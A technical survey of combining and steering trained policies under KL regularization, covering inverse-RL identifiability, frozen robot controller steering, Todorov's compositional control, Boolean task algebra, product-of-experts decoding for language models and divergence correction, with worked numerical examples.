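In the parking task, the new reward penalized touching the boundaries of the parking space. Customization raised the share of episodes without a violation from 58% to 96% for the policy trained by reinforcement learning, and from 11% to 66% for the imitation policy. The imitation policy's parking success rate also rose from 71% to 84%, apparently because the penalty guided the car into the space. But the car still touched a boundary in about a third of that policy's episodes, so such a penalty can't replace a hard constraint.

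Planning can also work with a learned model. *Residual-MPPI* (2024) plans short action sequences at run time, starting from samples of the frozen policy. On three simulated robots, its total rewards after 2,000 steps of data for its dynamics model were comparable to those of residual learning after 4 million steps. When the new reward is also unknown, *MEReQ* (2024) infers it from the moments when a person steps in to correct the robot.

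### What the log-probability has to mean

The derivation assumes that the old policy is optimal for its reward and temperature T. Testing the policy alone cannot refute this. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that any policy that gives every action some probability is exactly optimal for some reward, and T log π₀ is always one such reward. But that reward may not describe the behavior the engineer wants to keep. For example, if a driving policy hesitates at roundabouts because its training data included too few of them, T log π₀ rewards that hesitation.

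Habits cause the same problem, because the formula treats them the same way as grammar or safety. Suppose the recorded drivers chose the left lane over the right six to one because their exit was on the left. The policy then has an implied preference of 1.79T for the left lane on every road, and the lane bonus has to outweigh it. Similarly, a chatbot that opens with "Hello" 19 times out of 20 has an implied preference of 2.9T for that greeting, even if users like the alternative just as much.

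The log-probabilities also have to be sensible in the states the new policy visits, which may be rare in the old policy's training data. Li and colleagues call this the main limitation of their method. This limitation may explain the extra failures of the customized imitation policy, which spent nearly all its time in a lane that the original policy used much less. They suggest adding the known parts of the old objective, such as a collision penalty, to the new reward.

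A policy that always takes its best action contains much less information about its original reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that such a policy shows which action is best but not by how much. Its other actions have probability zero and a log-probability of minus infinity, so no finite bonus can change its behavior. Engineers sometimes add random noise to such a controller, but the width of the noise determines how strong the preferences appear. Halving the standard deviation of Gaussian noise quadruples the penalty for the same departure from the old action.

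When the temperature T is unknown, Li and colleagues tune k directly, since T appears only in the product ωT. This is enough to run the algorithm, but the engineer no longer knows how the two rewards are weighted against each other. A six-to-one preference corresponds to 1.79 units of reward at T = 1 but only 0.18 at T = 0.1. In practice, the engineer can measure performance on the old task separately and adjust k until any loss is acceptable.

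### What the policy cannot reveal

An optimal policy doesn't determine its reward, even when the temperature is known. With n states and m actions, a reward function has n × m numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only n × (m − 1) independent numbers. Cao and colleagues show that the n missing numbers are the values of the states, which can be anything.

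Suppose a robot at a junction takes the left door 80% of the time and the right door 20%, with T = 1. Each door leads to its own corridor. The robot may receive a reward of log 4, or 1.39, immediately for taking the left door or later in the left corridor. Both rewards produce the same policy, and they differ by a shaping term Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a number to each state. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that adding such a term never changes the optimal policy under entropy regularization.

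Other changes to the reward also can't be detected from the policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes among these shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leave the average unchanged. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes changes to the reward in situations the optimal policy never reaches.

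The shaping terms don't matter when the engineer only adds a reward. If the robot must now avoid wet floors, every route still passes through the same doors and corridors, and the routes rank the same under both versions of the old reward. The difference in value between any two policies is also the same under the original and the shaped reward. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) relies on this property to pretrain a reward from a cloned policy.

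After someone swaps the corridors behind the doors, the robot should still prefer the left door if the reward is attached to the door, but it should switch to the right door if the reward is in the corridor. Using T log π₀ as the reward always attaches it to the door, which is wrong in the second case. A heavier load or a slippery road can cause the same error, since it changes where actions lead. Cao and colleagues show that also observing optimal behavior for the same reward in a sufficiently different environment, or under a different discount rate, would identify the reward up to a constant. An engineer with one frozen policy usually has no such second policy. The problem doesn't arise in plain text generation, because adding a token to a prefix always has the same result.

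Adding a new way to end the task, such as an emergency stop that the old policy never had, is also risky. The values no longer cancel, because the episode can now end in a state where the old task still had reward left to collect. With discrete actions, log π₀ is never positive, so each further step counts as a penalty and stopping looks better than it should. The engineer has to set a stopping penalty by hand.

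### Steering frozen robot controllers

Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, study a stricter case, in which nobody may retrain the controller or collect new data. They cloned a controller π₀ from recorded runs of simulated robots and froze it. From the same recordings they trained a second policy ρ, the goal policy, to favor actions that suit a new goal. At run time they multiply the two:

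π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s)^α · ρ(a|s)^(1−α).

The KL-regularized alternative treats log ρ as the reward and gives π₀ · ρ^(1/β). If β = α/(1−α), raising this distribution to the power α and renormalizing gives the product π₀^α · ρ^(1−α). An α of 0.5 corresponds to β = 1, and 0.9 corresponds to β = 9. Both policies are Gaussian, and raising a Gaussian to a power changes its variance but not its mean. The robot always executes the mean, so both rules produce the same actions. The product's variance is larger by a factor of 1/α. Hossain and colleagues give this factor as 1 + β, which equals 1/α only at α = 0.5. The KL-regularized rule uses log ρ where Li and colleagues use a learned residual value, but the training of ρ doesn't ensure that it accounts for later consequences in the same way.

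The center of the product depends on each policy's standard deviation. Suppose the controller's distribution is centered on a torque of 0 and the goal policy's on a torque of 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. At α = 0.5, the robot applies 0.5. If the goal policy's standard deviation is 1 instead, the robot applies 0.01. Hossain and colleagues compare this with an additive baseline that averages the two centers and the two standard deviations, which gives 0.5 in both cases.

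The experiments covered 13 settings on four tasks, with three goals per task that emphasized speed, balance or efficiency. Each combination was run for 25 episodes, for a total of 3,900. Steering helped in 4 of the 12 task-goal pairs, made no clear difference in 5 and hurt in 3. The gains in goal-weighted return were between 55 and 144 points. The losses were 291, 878 and 2,030 points, all on speed goals, where the controller was already close to its top speed.

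This split overstates steering's performance, because Hossain and colleagues chose the best setting for each pair after seeing the results. With α fixed at 0.5, steering beat the frozen controller in only 2 of the 12 pairs and averaged a return of 1,036, compared with 1,507 for the controller alone.

They also propose choosing α in advance by limiting the divergence from the controller. They describe the results as near-optimal. But by a learned evaluator's estimate, a limit of 0.1 nats captured only about 30% of the available gain for one robot's speed goal, while a limit of 1 nat captured all of it.

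Hossain and colleagues consider robustness to a bad goal policy their main result. They damaged the goal policy in several ways and measured the average return. The frozen controller alone scored 1,411.

| Goal policy | Used alone | Averaged with the controller | Multiplied with the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertrained | 200 | 753 | 1,110 |
| Noise added to its weights | 194 | 362 | 640 |
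| Random weights | 86 | 164 | 1,500 |

Averaging collapses because the damaged centers keep their full influence. Multiplication works best with random weights because an untrained network produces wide distributions that barely change the product. Random weights contain no information about the goal, so the 89-point advantage over the frozen controller is probably noise. With noisy weights, multiplication loses more than half of the controller's return because it weights a policy by its confidence, and the damaged network still produces narrow distributions.

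On harder tasks, the result depended on the training data. With "medium-replay" recordings, raising α from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced the number of harmed pairs from 8 of 9 to 2. With "medium-expert" recordings, which include an expert's runs, steering hurt at least 8 of 9 pairs at every α. By Hossain and colleagues' own counts, it hurt all 9 only at α = 0.9, although they state that it did so at every α. They scored these tests by the simulator's original reward, so a robot whose goal was to give up speed for efficiency could count as harmed for doing so. Some failures were still clear, such as a two-legged walker with a speed goal that scored 4,920 with the frozen controller and between 62 and 399 with steering.

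At α = 0.9 the walker scored 78, and Hossain and colleagues conclude that the controller's competence sets the limit and that tuning can't remove it. That conclusion is too strong, because they tested nothing above 0.9, and an α of 0.9 doesn't make the action 90% the controller's. If the goal policy's standard deviation is a fifth of the controller's, the goal policy still has 74% of the influence on the center. As α approaches 1, the product approaches the frozen controller, so a high enough α would avoid most of the damage, though it would also remove most of the steering.

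In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, the cloned controller never reached the goal, and every combination of it with the goal policy also scored zero. This is a clear example of the coverage problem, because the controller produced no successful behavior for the reweighting to build on.

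## When separately trained policies combine exactly

Hossain and colleagues multiplied a frozen controller by a goal policy without a proof that the product was the best policy for both aims. For some combinations, a proven formula gives the optimal policy for the combined task from policies that are each optimal for one task, so no further training is needed. The optimal policy is close to a mixture of the two separate policies if an output has to satisfy at least one of two constraints, and is a product of them if it has to satisfy both.

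### Mixing policies to satisfy either constraint

Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009), considers control problems with the same passive dynamics, the same rewards along the way and the same terminal states. Only the final reward differs. Suppose someone has solved K such problems and now faces a new one whose final reward r is related to the old ones by

r = β log Σ wₖ exp(rₖ/β), with positive weights wₖ.

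The desirability of a terminal state is exp(r/β), so at every terminal state the new desirability is Σ wₖzₖ, the weighted sum of the old ones. The desirability of every other state follows from the linear equation, which is the same for all the problems. A weighted sum of solutions to a linear equation is also a solution. Since Σ wₖzₖ solves the equation and has the right values at the terminal states, it is the new desirability everywhere.

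Substituting this sum into the formula for the optimal controller gives

u*(s′|s) = Σ mₖ(s) · uₖ(s′|s), with mₖ(s) = wₖzₖ(s) / Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ(s).

The new controller is a mixture of the old ones, with weights that depend on the state. Each old controller gets more weight in states from which its own goal is easy to reach.

In the earlier corridor, the robot had to reach a charger in cell 3 without entering cell 0, and the desirabilities of cells 1 and 2 were 1/3 and 2/3. This example replaces the person in cell 0 with a slower charger, where exp(r/β) is 1/4, compared with 1 at the fast charger in cell 3. For a robot that must finish in cell 0, the desirabilities of cells 1 and 2 are 2/3 and 1/3. Adding the two solutions with weights 1 and 1/4 gives 1/2 for cell 1 and 3/4 for cell 2. In cell 1, the fast charger's controller makes up (1/3)/(1/2), or two thirds, of the mixture. It always steps right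 there, and the other controller steps right 25% of the time, so the mixture steps right 75% of the time. In cell 2, the fast charger's share rises to eight ninths.

Text scored only when it is complete always meets Todorov's conditions, and the result takes a simpler form. The weight of a response under the new reward is π₀ · exp(r/β) = Σ wₖ · π₀ · exp(rₖ/β) = Σ wₖZₖπₖ. For each prompt, a developer can therefore pick one policy at random, with probability proportional to wₖZₖ, and sample the whole response from it. For hard constraints with equal weights, Zₖ is the probability that a response from the reference policy satisfies constraint k.

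The combined reward is a log-sum-exp, which is close to the larger of its inputs when β is small. With equal weights of 1/2 and rewards of 1 and 0, it is 0.93 at β = 0.1 and 0.51, close to the average, at β = 10. It is also higher for outputs that satisfy several constraints at once. Suppose that in the running four-response example, the first constraint permits C and D as before, and a second permits B and D.

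| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned on the first constraint | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Conditioned on the second constraint | 0 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Sum of desirabilities, equal weights | 0 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Conditioned on at least one | 0 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Conditioned on both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sum counts D twice, so D is about twice as likely as it would be under exact conditioning on "at least one". No mixture of the first two rows can produce the last row, because any mixture gives B or C some probability.

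Todorov tested the theorem on a simulated two-joint arm with about 20 million states, mixing the optimal controllers for two targets. The hand went to one target or the other depending on where it started, and could switch targets if pushed on the way. The targets were far apart, and Todorov notes that closer targets would produce a controller that interpolates between them. *Compositionality of Linearly Solvable Optimal Control in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) extends the theorem to several cooperating agents, with the same state-dependent weights.

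### Agents that choose actions

Todorov's controller sets the probabilities of the next state directly. Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, carried the theorem over to reinforcement learning agents that choose actions. With Qₖ(s, a) for the soft value of an action in task k, and weights that add up to one, the value for the combined task is

Q(s, a) = β log Σ wₖ exp(Qₖ(s, a)/β).

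The tasks must end in the same states and differ only in their rewards in those states, as in Todorov's theorem. Transitions must also be deterministic, because random transitions make the equation for the desirability nonlinear. As β goes to zero, Q approaches the largest of the Qₖ, regardless of the weights.

*Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023) gives another proof, starting from the terminal states. The value there is the final reward, so any exact rule for combining values must match the rule for combining rewards. The log-sum-exp also remains exact in all earlier states, but averaging does not. Van Niekerk and colleagues present the average of two value functions only as an approximate way to satisfy both tasks.

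*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) gives exact rules for combining goal-reaching tasks with "both", "either" and "not". Suppose one task accepts charger A or B and another accepts B or C, so only B satisfies both. An ordinary value function describes the best route to the nearest acceptable charger. If A is nearest for one task and C for the other, neither function contains any information about B. The paper therefore trains an extended value function, which stores a separate value for each goal. The agent takes the larger of the two tasks' values for "either" and the smaller for "both". For "not", it adds the values from a task where every goal is good to those from a task where every goal is bad, then subtracts the original task's values.

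In a grid world with four rooms, an agent learned two tasks separately, reaching either of the top two rooms and reaching either of the left two rooms. It could then solve all 16 tasks that can be built from those two with AND, OR and NOT. In a video game, an agent that had separately learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares could then, without more training, collect just the objects that were both blue and square.

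The algebra requires deterministic transitions, rewards that differ only at the goals, and only two possible rewards at a goal, one for good and one for bad. Without the last condition, the three combination rules still hold, but the full set of logical laws does not. The agents take the highest-valued action, with no KL penalty to keep them near an earlier policy, so the algebra doesn't solve the problem of adding a constraint while changing existing behavior as little as possible.

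The condition on rewards seems to exclude constraints on the route, such as staying off wet floors, unless the state records which constraints have been violated. *Skill Machines* (2024), a later extension of the algebra, adds this record to the state. Reaching the charger with no violations is then a goal like any other, though the agent has to learn values for states that include the record. A language model's prefix already contains such a record, because it includes every token so far.

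*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) shows that, with deterministic transitions, the algebra needs only two base tasks, one where all goals are good and one where all are bad. The best route to a goal is the same whether or not a task counts the goal as good, so every extended value function can be assembled goal by goal from the value functions of those two tasks. The agent can apply the logical operations to lists of goals and then look up the values for each goal on the resulting list.

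When transitions are random, the combined policy may not be optimal. Suppose a corridor leads to charger A 60% of the time and otherwise nowhere, while an elevator leads to A half the time and to B the other half. If either charger will do, the elevator always works. But an agent that evaluates one charger at a time sees a 60% chance for the corridor and 50% for the elevator, so it takes the corridor. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that in some environments every non-empty set of goals has its own optimal action, and 16 goals have 65,535 such sets. They also trained agents in a grid with 16 goals where moves sometimes slipped in a random direction. Combined policies stayed close to the optimum when slips were rare and fell further below it as the slip probability rose to 50%.

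### Multiplying policies to satisfy both

For whole responses, a different formula covers sums of rewards. Suppose each policy πₖ maximizes its own reward rₖ minus β times the KL divergence from the same reference π₀. The tilted formula then gives πₖ/π₀ = exp(rₖ/β)/Zₖ. If the new reward is Σ αₖrₖ, where αₖ is the weight on reward k, its optimal policy is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · Π [ πₖ(y)/π₀(y) ]^αₖ.

Each normalizing constant Zₖ is the same for all responses to a prompt, so renormalizing removes it. With two hard constraints and weights of 1, a response that violates either constraint has a ratio of zero, so the combined policy gives it zero probability. Responses that satisfy both keep their relative probabilities under the reference, so the combined policy is the reference conditioned on both constraints.

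With weights of 1, the formula becomes π₁π₂/π₀. Each policy already contains the reference's tendencies in grammar, tone and everything else, so multiplying the two policies without dividing by the reference, π₀, would count those tendencies twice.

Many implementations instead use weights that sum to one. The reference then disappears from the formula, but each reward is scaled down by its weight. Suppose two policies were each trained at β = 0.1 with a reward of 1 for meeting a constraint, which multiplies the odds of compliance by about 22,000. Weights of 1/2 reduce this factor to 148. If the reference meets each constraint 20% of the time and the two are independent, compliance with each falls from 99.98% to 97.4%.

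The formula has four premises, and they fail in different ways.

The policies must share a reference. If π₂ was trained from another model π₀′, its ratio to π₀ includes the factor π₀′/π₀, so every difference between the two base models enters the product as if it came from the second reward. Dividing π₂ by π₀′ instead fixes this, if π₀′ is available.

The policies must also be trained with the same β. A policy trained at β = 0.05 has log-ratios twice as large as it would at 0.1, so combining it with a policy trained at 0.1 gives its reward twice the weight. Halving its exponent corrects this exactly, but the developer needs to know both values of β to make the correction.

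The combination is exact only if each policy is optimal for its reward. In practice, training stops early, and a network may not be able to represent the optimum. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) points out that the product is still optimal for the weighted sum of the policies' implicit rewards, β log(πₖ/π₀). These may differ from the rewards the developers intended. For example, if training for politeness also made answers longer, the product includes that preference for length. If training had no KL penalty, there is no β to convert the log-ratios into units of reward, and their size depends on when training stopped.

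Finally, the new reward must be a weighted sum of the old ones, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. A reward of 1 for answers that are both polite and brief, and 0 for all others, is not such a sum, because a sum gives partial credit for meeting one condition. Hamidieh and colleagues show that if a weighted sum is within ε of the new reward on every response, the product's divergence from the true optimum is at most ε²/(2β²). At β = 0.1, this bound is 0.5 nats for ε = 0.1 and 4.5 nats for ε = 0.3.

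The formula applies to complete responses and doesn't imply that values add up the same way at each step. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that when rewards are averaged, the average of the separate value functions is only an upper bound on the true value.

### Changing β or the weights after training

With only one trained policy, the formula can be used to change β after training. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that raising the ratio π/π₀ to a power λ gives the policy that training with coefficient β/λ would have produced. In the running example, training at β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of compliance by 7.4. Raising this factor to the fifth power gives 22,000, the factor for β = 0.1.

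Liu and colleagues apply the power to each next token's probabilities when generating text, which only approximates the whole-response formula. They asked a 7-billion-parameter chat model how to make a fake credit card. It gave instructions at λ = 0 (the reference), warned against the idea at λ = 1, and gave a warning that started to lose coherence at λ = 10. Running two models doubles the time and memory, so they suggest using the method to find a good β and then retraining at that value.

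In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) use the product for several policies, with weights that add up to one. Their method, multi-objective decoding, requires one trained model per objective. A user can then choose any weights, whereas retraining requires a new model for every choice. When the method combined three assistants trained separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, with equal weights, it achieved 12.8% more reward overall than averaging their parameters did. It balanced harmlessness against humor less well than retraining did.

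These comparisons use reward scores. Shi and colleagues always chose the token with the highest combined score instead of sampling, and they note that this made it impossible to measure divergence from the reference. A high score also doesn't mean that the combined policy behaves like one trained on the combined reward, since two policies can earn the same reward in different ways.

### Predicting the result of training

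Hamidieh and colleagues studied that question with PoEM (Product of Experts Mixing). They trained sets of small language models, mostly with 0.6 billion parameters. The models in each set started from the same model, and each was trained on a different reward. The researchers used the product of these "experts" to predict the policy that reinforcement learning would produce for another reward, then trained a policy on that reward and compared the two.

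The weights for a new reward are often unknown, so PoEM estimates them. It computes the new reward and each expert's log-ratio for several responses to each of a few hundred prompts. It then subtracts each quantity's average over the responses to the same prompt, because a reward that depends only on the prompt doesn't affect the optimal policy. A linear regression of the rewards on the log-ratios gives the weights. If the experts' original rewards are available, the regression can use those instead of the log-ratios. About 100 prompts with four responses each gave nearly the same weights as the full set, but using 25 prompts noticeably reduced the combined policy's reward.

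On math problems, Hamidieh and colleagues combined an expert trained for correct answers with one trained for short answers, using three different pairs of known weights. The product struck nearly the same balance between accuracy and length as the policy trained on the combined reward, with accuracy within 1.3 percentage points and average length within 15 tokens. The best single expert was off by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens.

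They also tested combined rewards with four more groups of experts. The experts in two groups had learned 20 simple properties of text that a program can compute, such as formality and sentence length, and those in the other two had learned from reward models. The table gives medians for each group. The reward error is the gap between the product's gain in reward and the trained policy's gain, divided by the trained policy's gain. The distance is the product's divergence from the trained policy divided by the reference's divergence from it, so a value below 1 means that the product is closer to the trained policy than the reference is.

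| Experts | Training algorithm | Reward error, fitted weights | Distance, known weights | Product closer than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text properties | GRPO | 0.28 | 0.24 | 32 of 32 |
| Text properties | DPO | 0.19 | 1.05 | 13 of 32 |
| Four reward models | PPO | 0.05 | 0.29 | 8 of 8 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | PPO | 0.07 | 0.58 | 3 of 3 |

GRPO and PPO are reinforcement learning algorithms that train a model on responses it generates during training. DPO trains offline, on fixed pairs of better and worse responses. In these tests, the DPO products earned about the same reward as the trained policy but were usually no closer to it than the unmodified reference was. A developer using such a product to preview a new constraint could therefore predict the increase in reward fairly well, but would predict other changes in the model poorly.

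Two reinforcement learning runs on the same reward don't match exactly either. Hamidieh and colleagues repeated the training with a different random seed for nine combined rewards in the GRPO group. The second run and the product had the same median reward error, although the second run had the smaller error on six of the nine. The product also didn't consistently outperform simpler methods. In the GRPO group, the expert with the largest weight did about as well on reward by itself.

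The results for text properties required a correction because GRPO and DPO both discard the scale of the reward. GRPO, as used there, divides rewards by their standard deviation, and DPO uses only which response in a pair is better. A policy trained on an average of several rewards therefore moves about as far from the reference as a policy trained on one. But averaging several experts' log-ratios shrinks them, because unrelated changes partly cancel. PoEM restores the size by multiplying the combined log-ratio by a factor calculated from the experts' log-ratios on the reference's responses. For equally weighted and unrelated experts of equal size, the factor is the square root of their number, or 2 for four experts. Without it, the product stayed too close to the reference, especially when it combined many rewards. The PPO groups didn't need the correction because their training preserved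 the reward's scale.

### Rewards outside the set

A new constraint will rarely be an exact weighted sum of old rewards. The product can still work if training on the constraint would produce a policy whose log-ratio is close to a combination of the experts' log-ratios, which is more common. Hamidieh and colleagues took ten experts trained on different reward models and left out each in turn. The log-ratios of the other nine explained a median of 88% of the variation in the missing expert's log-ratio, while their rewards explained only 50% of the variation in its reward. Policies trained for different purposes therefore seem to change in overlapping ways.

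Before generating anything, PoEM computes a coverage score for a new reward, which is the share of the reward's variation that the fitted combination explains on held-out prompts. The score measures how well the experts span the reward, not how much probability the reference gives to wanted outputs. Hamidieh and colleagues counted a text-property reward as covered if it scored above 0.3. For the ten reward models, which all scored lower, they used a variant of the score and counted the top half as covered.

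They then predicted 50 held-out experts from the others in their groups. A prediction failed if it recovered less than half of the trained policy's gain in reward and ended up no closer to that policy than the reference was. Three of the 23 covered predictions failed, all in the DPO group, compared with 15 of the 27 uncovered ones. Coverage is a useful filter, but the test for success is lenient. The median covered prediction recovered between 55% and 69% of the gain, depending on the group, much less than for combined rewards. Strengthening the combination didn't fix the predictions for uncovered rewards, because the experts lacked the necessary direction of change.

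How well the product matches the target depends heavily on how similar the experts are to it. In one test, the target was a policy trained on an 8-billion-parameter reward model. A product of five experts trained on smaller reward models from the same family matched the target's reward, and on 325 of 347 prompts it was closer to the target than a second training run was. A product of nine experts trained on unrelated reward models recovered 60% of the gain, while best-of-16 sampling from the reference recovered 70%.

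The coverage score can miss rare responses, which is its most serious gap for someone adding a constraint. The score is an average over the sampled responses, and Hamidieh and colleagues note that a response missing from the sample can dominate the product's error without affecting coverage. If a chatbot reveals a customer's address once in 100,000 responses, a sample of a few thousand would probably not include an example. The regression would then have no evidence about that behavior, and the coverage score could be high even if none of the experts had learned to avoid it.

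## Why adding values or logits fails over many steps

The product formula is exact for complete responses, but a sampler generates one token at a time. Choosing each token correctly requires the probability that the current prefix will lead to a response that meets all the constraints. Separately trained policies and value estimates give this probability only for individual constraints.

### Two constraints that exclude each other

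Suppose a response must contain both a warning and an apology. The frozen model starts with prefix 1 or prefix 2, each with probability 1/2. Prefix 1 leaves room for only one more sentence, which can hold the warning or the apology but not both. Prefix 2 leaves plenty of room for both, and the model includes each independently of the other.

| | Prefix 1 | Prefix 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning | 0.5 | 0.4 |
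| Chance of an apology | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Product of the two chances | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| True chance of both | 0 | 0.16 |

A sampler that multiplies the two desirabilities picks prefix 1 with probability 0.25/0.41, or 61%, while the exact rule never picks it. Adding the two soft values gives the same 61%, because a soft value is β times the log of a desirability. Multiplying the next-token probabilities of two policies, each conditioned on one constraint, and dividing by the reference policy's probabilities also gives 61%.

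After prefix 1, the first policy puts all its probability on sentences with a warning, and the second puts all of its probability on sentences with an apology. Their product is zero everywhere, so there is nothing to sample. Trained networks give the excluded sentences small probabilities instead of zero. The sampler then renormalizes and produces a fluent response that breaks at least one constraint, with no sign of the failure.

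The true joint desirability equals the product of the separate desirabilities plus a covariance, which is positive when responses that do well on one constraint tend to do well on the other. The covariance is −0.25 after prefix 1 and zero after prefix 2. If the same half of the responses met both constraints, it would be +0.25, and multiplying would underestimate the prefix's joint desirability. Multiplying is harmless when the covariance changes every candidate token's estimate by the same factor, but here the covariance affects only one of the two prefixes.

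If the weights add up to one, an implementation averages the soft values instead of adding them. With equal weights, the estimate for each prefix is the square root of the product, giving 0.5 for prefix 1 and 0.4 for prefix 2. These estimates still rank the prefixes in the wrong order, and both are too high because the average is only an upper bound.

### Why averaged values are too high

Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, proposed averaging to make a robot do several tasks at once. Ten basic tasks can be combined in 1,023 ways, so training a policy for each combination is impractical. Instead, they learned a soft value function Qₖ(s, a) for each task and averaged the functions for the tasks they needed. A robot arm that had learned to stack Lego blocks could then stack them while avoiding a tower of other blocks. Todorov's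 mixing rule would not suit this task because it produces a controller that stacks the blocks or avoids the tower, not necessarily both.

Haarnoja and colleagues proved that the divergence between the separate policies limits the loss from this approximation. The loss is small if the policies are similar, or if one gives equal probability to the actions that the other distinguishes between. Stacking near a tower is an example of the second case, because most motions are nowhere near the tower.

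*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto et al., 2019) examines what happens when the policies do conflict. Suppose a robot chooses between two rooms and can press only one button. The left room has two buttons. One earns 1 on the first task and 0 on the second, and the other earns 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The right room has a single button that earns 0.75 on both tasks. The robot's reward is the average of the two tasks' rewards.

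Each task's value function gives the left room about 1 and the right room 0.75, and so does their average. But any button in the left room earns an average of only 0.5. Each value function is calculated as if the robot will then follow that task's own best policy, but the robot can't press both buttons. Hunt and colleagues call this method compositional optimism. This failure doesn't require a damaged or badly trained policy, unlike the collapse of averaging in the frozen robot controllers described earlier.

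### The divergence correction

The overestimate has an exact formula. With weight w on the first task and 1 − w on the second, the true value is

Q(s, a) = w·Q₁(s, a) + (1 − w)·Q₂(s, a) − C(s, a),

and the correction C satisfies

C(s, a) = −βγ · E[ log Σ π₁(a′|s′)^w · π₂(a′|s′)^(1−w) · exp(−C(s′, a′)/β) ].

The sum runs over the next actions a′, and E averages over the next states s′. The discount γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Hunt and colleagues use an entropy bonus with temperature β, so their reference policy is uniform.

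The equation comes from taking the soft maximum of the combined value at the next state. Because each separate policy is πₖ = exp((Qₖ − Vₖ)/β), this soft maximum equals w·V₁ + (1 − w)·V₂ plus β times the logarithm in the equation. Averaging already accounts for the first two terms, so the third is the error.

The sum measures how much the two policies overlap at the next state, giving less weight to actions that lead to further disagreement. If the policies are identical from then on, the sum is 1, its logarithm is 0, and no correction is needed. Applying the equation repeatedly, starting from C = 0, solves it. After the first pass, C accounts for disagreement one step ahead and is a multiple of the Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence. Each later pass extends this by one step, so the final C is a discounted total of future divergence between the policies.

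In the room example with β = 0.1, equal weights and no discounting, the policies overlap by only 0.0135 at the two buttons, so C is −0.1 × log 0.0135, or 0.43. Subtracting C lowers the left room's value from 1 to 0.57, which is the true reward of 0.5 plus a small bonus for choosing a button at random. The right room, at 0.75, is then the better choice.

### Tests on conflicting tasks

Hunt and colleagues first compared the correction with averaging and with generalized policy improvement on an 8-by-8 grid. Generalized policy improvement estimates how much each old policy would earn on the new task and uses the highest estimate for each action. It is pessimistic because its estimates don't account for behavior better than the old policies, but it guarantees a result at least as good as the best of them.

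| Pair of tasks | Averaging | Generalized policy improvement | Divergence correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left, go right | Never commits to a side | Does well | Optimal |
| Go left, go up | Does well | Often serves only one task | Optimal |
| Separate rewards in one corner, a smaller shared reward in another | Does poorly | Does poorly | Optimal |

The last pair is the room example on a larger scale. The two policies agree almost all the way to the wrong corner and conflict only there, so comparing their next actions at the start would not have revealed the problem.

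They then set up the same conflict for four simulated bodies: a moving point, a jointed arm, a jumping ball and a four-legged walker. Averaging did poorly on all four, while the corrected policy found the shared reward. Generalized policy improvement did well with the ball and the walker but not with the point or the arm. A network trained directly on the combined rewards, with the weight w as an input, did well on everything except the walker. When the walker's two tasks had no shared solution, averaging left it standing between the two targets.

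The designer can learn the correction from the same experience that trained the separate policies, without having recorded both rewards together. But the correction is another value function, with its own errors. Its training target depends on two policies and on its own estimates at later steps, and the network has to be accurate at every weight w. Hunt and colleagues also tried learning C only at equal weights and multiplying it by 4w(1 − w) for other weights, which would be exact if, among other things, both policies were Gaussian with the same variance. This approximation worked almost as well, except with the moving point.

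The formula extends to N policies by including all of them in the product, but Hunt and colleagues warn that the correction then becomes much harder to learn. The network must cover every combination of N weights, and it needs sample actions from the region where all N policies overlap, which may be tiny. Corrections learned for pairs don't solve this, because three constraints can be compatible two at a time and still be impossible to satisfy together. For example, each might need its own sentence in a response that has room for only two. For large sets of policies, Hunt and colleagues suggest that generalized policy improvement may be more practical.

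### The same error in next-token probabilities

Logits are the scores that a language model computes for each token before converting them to probabilities. Adding the weighted logits of several models multiplies their next-token probabilities, and a local decoder then renormalizes the result at every token. Most systems sample from a product of language models this way, including the multi-objective decoding and PoEM methods in the previous section.

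*Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) shows the error with two-token responses. Two policies each have weight 1/2. Both choose 0 as the first token with probability 3/8 and 1 with probability 5/8. After 0, both choose a or b with equal probability. After 1, the first policy picks a 90% of the time and the second picks b 90% of the time.

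| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Exact product | Local decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0a | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0b | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 1a | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| 1b | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |

The exact product multiplies the two policies' probabilities for each whole response and takes the square root. The result is 0.1875 for all four responses, so each should have probability 1/4 after normalizing. The local decoder uses only the first-token probabilities to choose the first token. The policies agree on these, so it starts with 1 with probability 5/8 instead of the correct 1/2.

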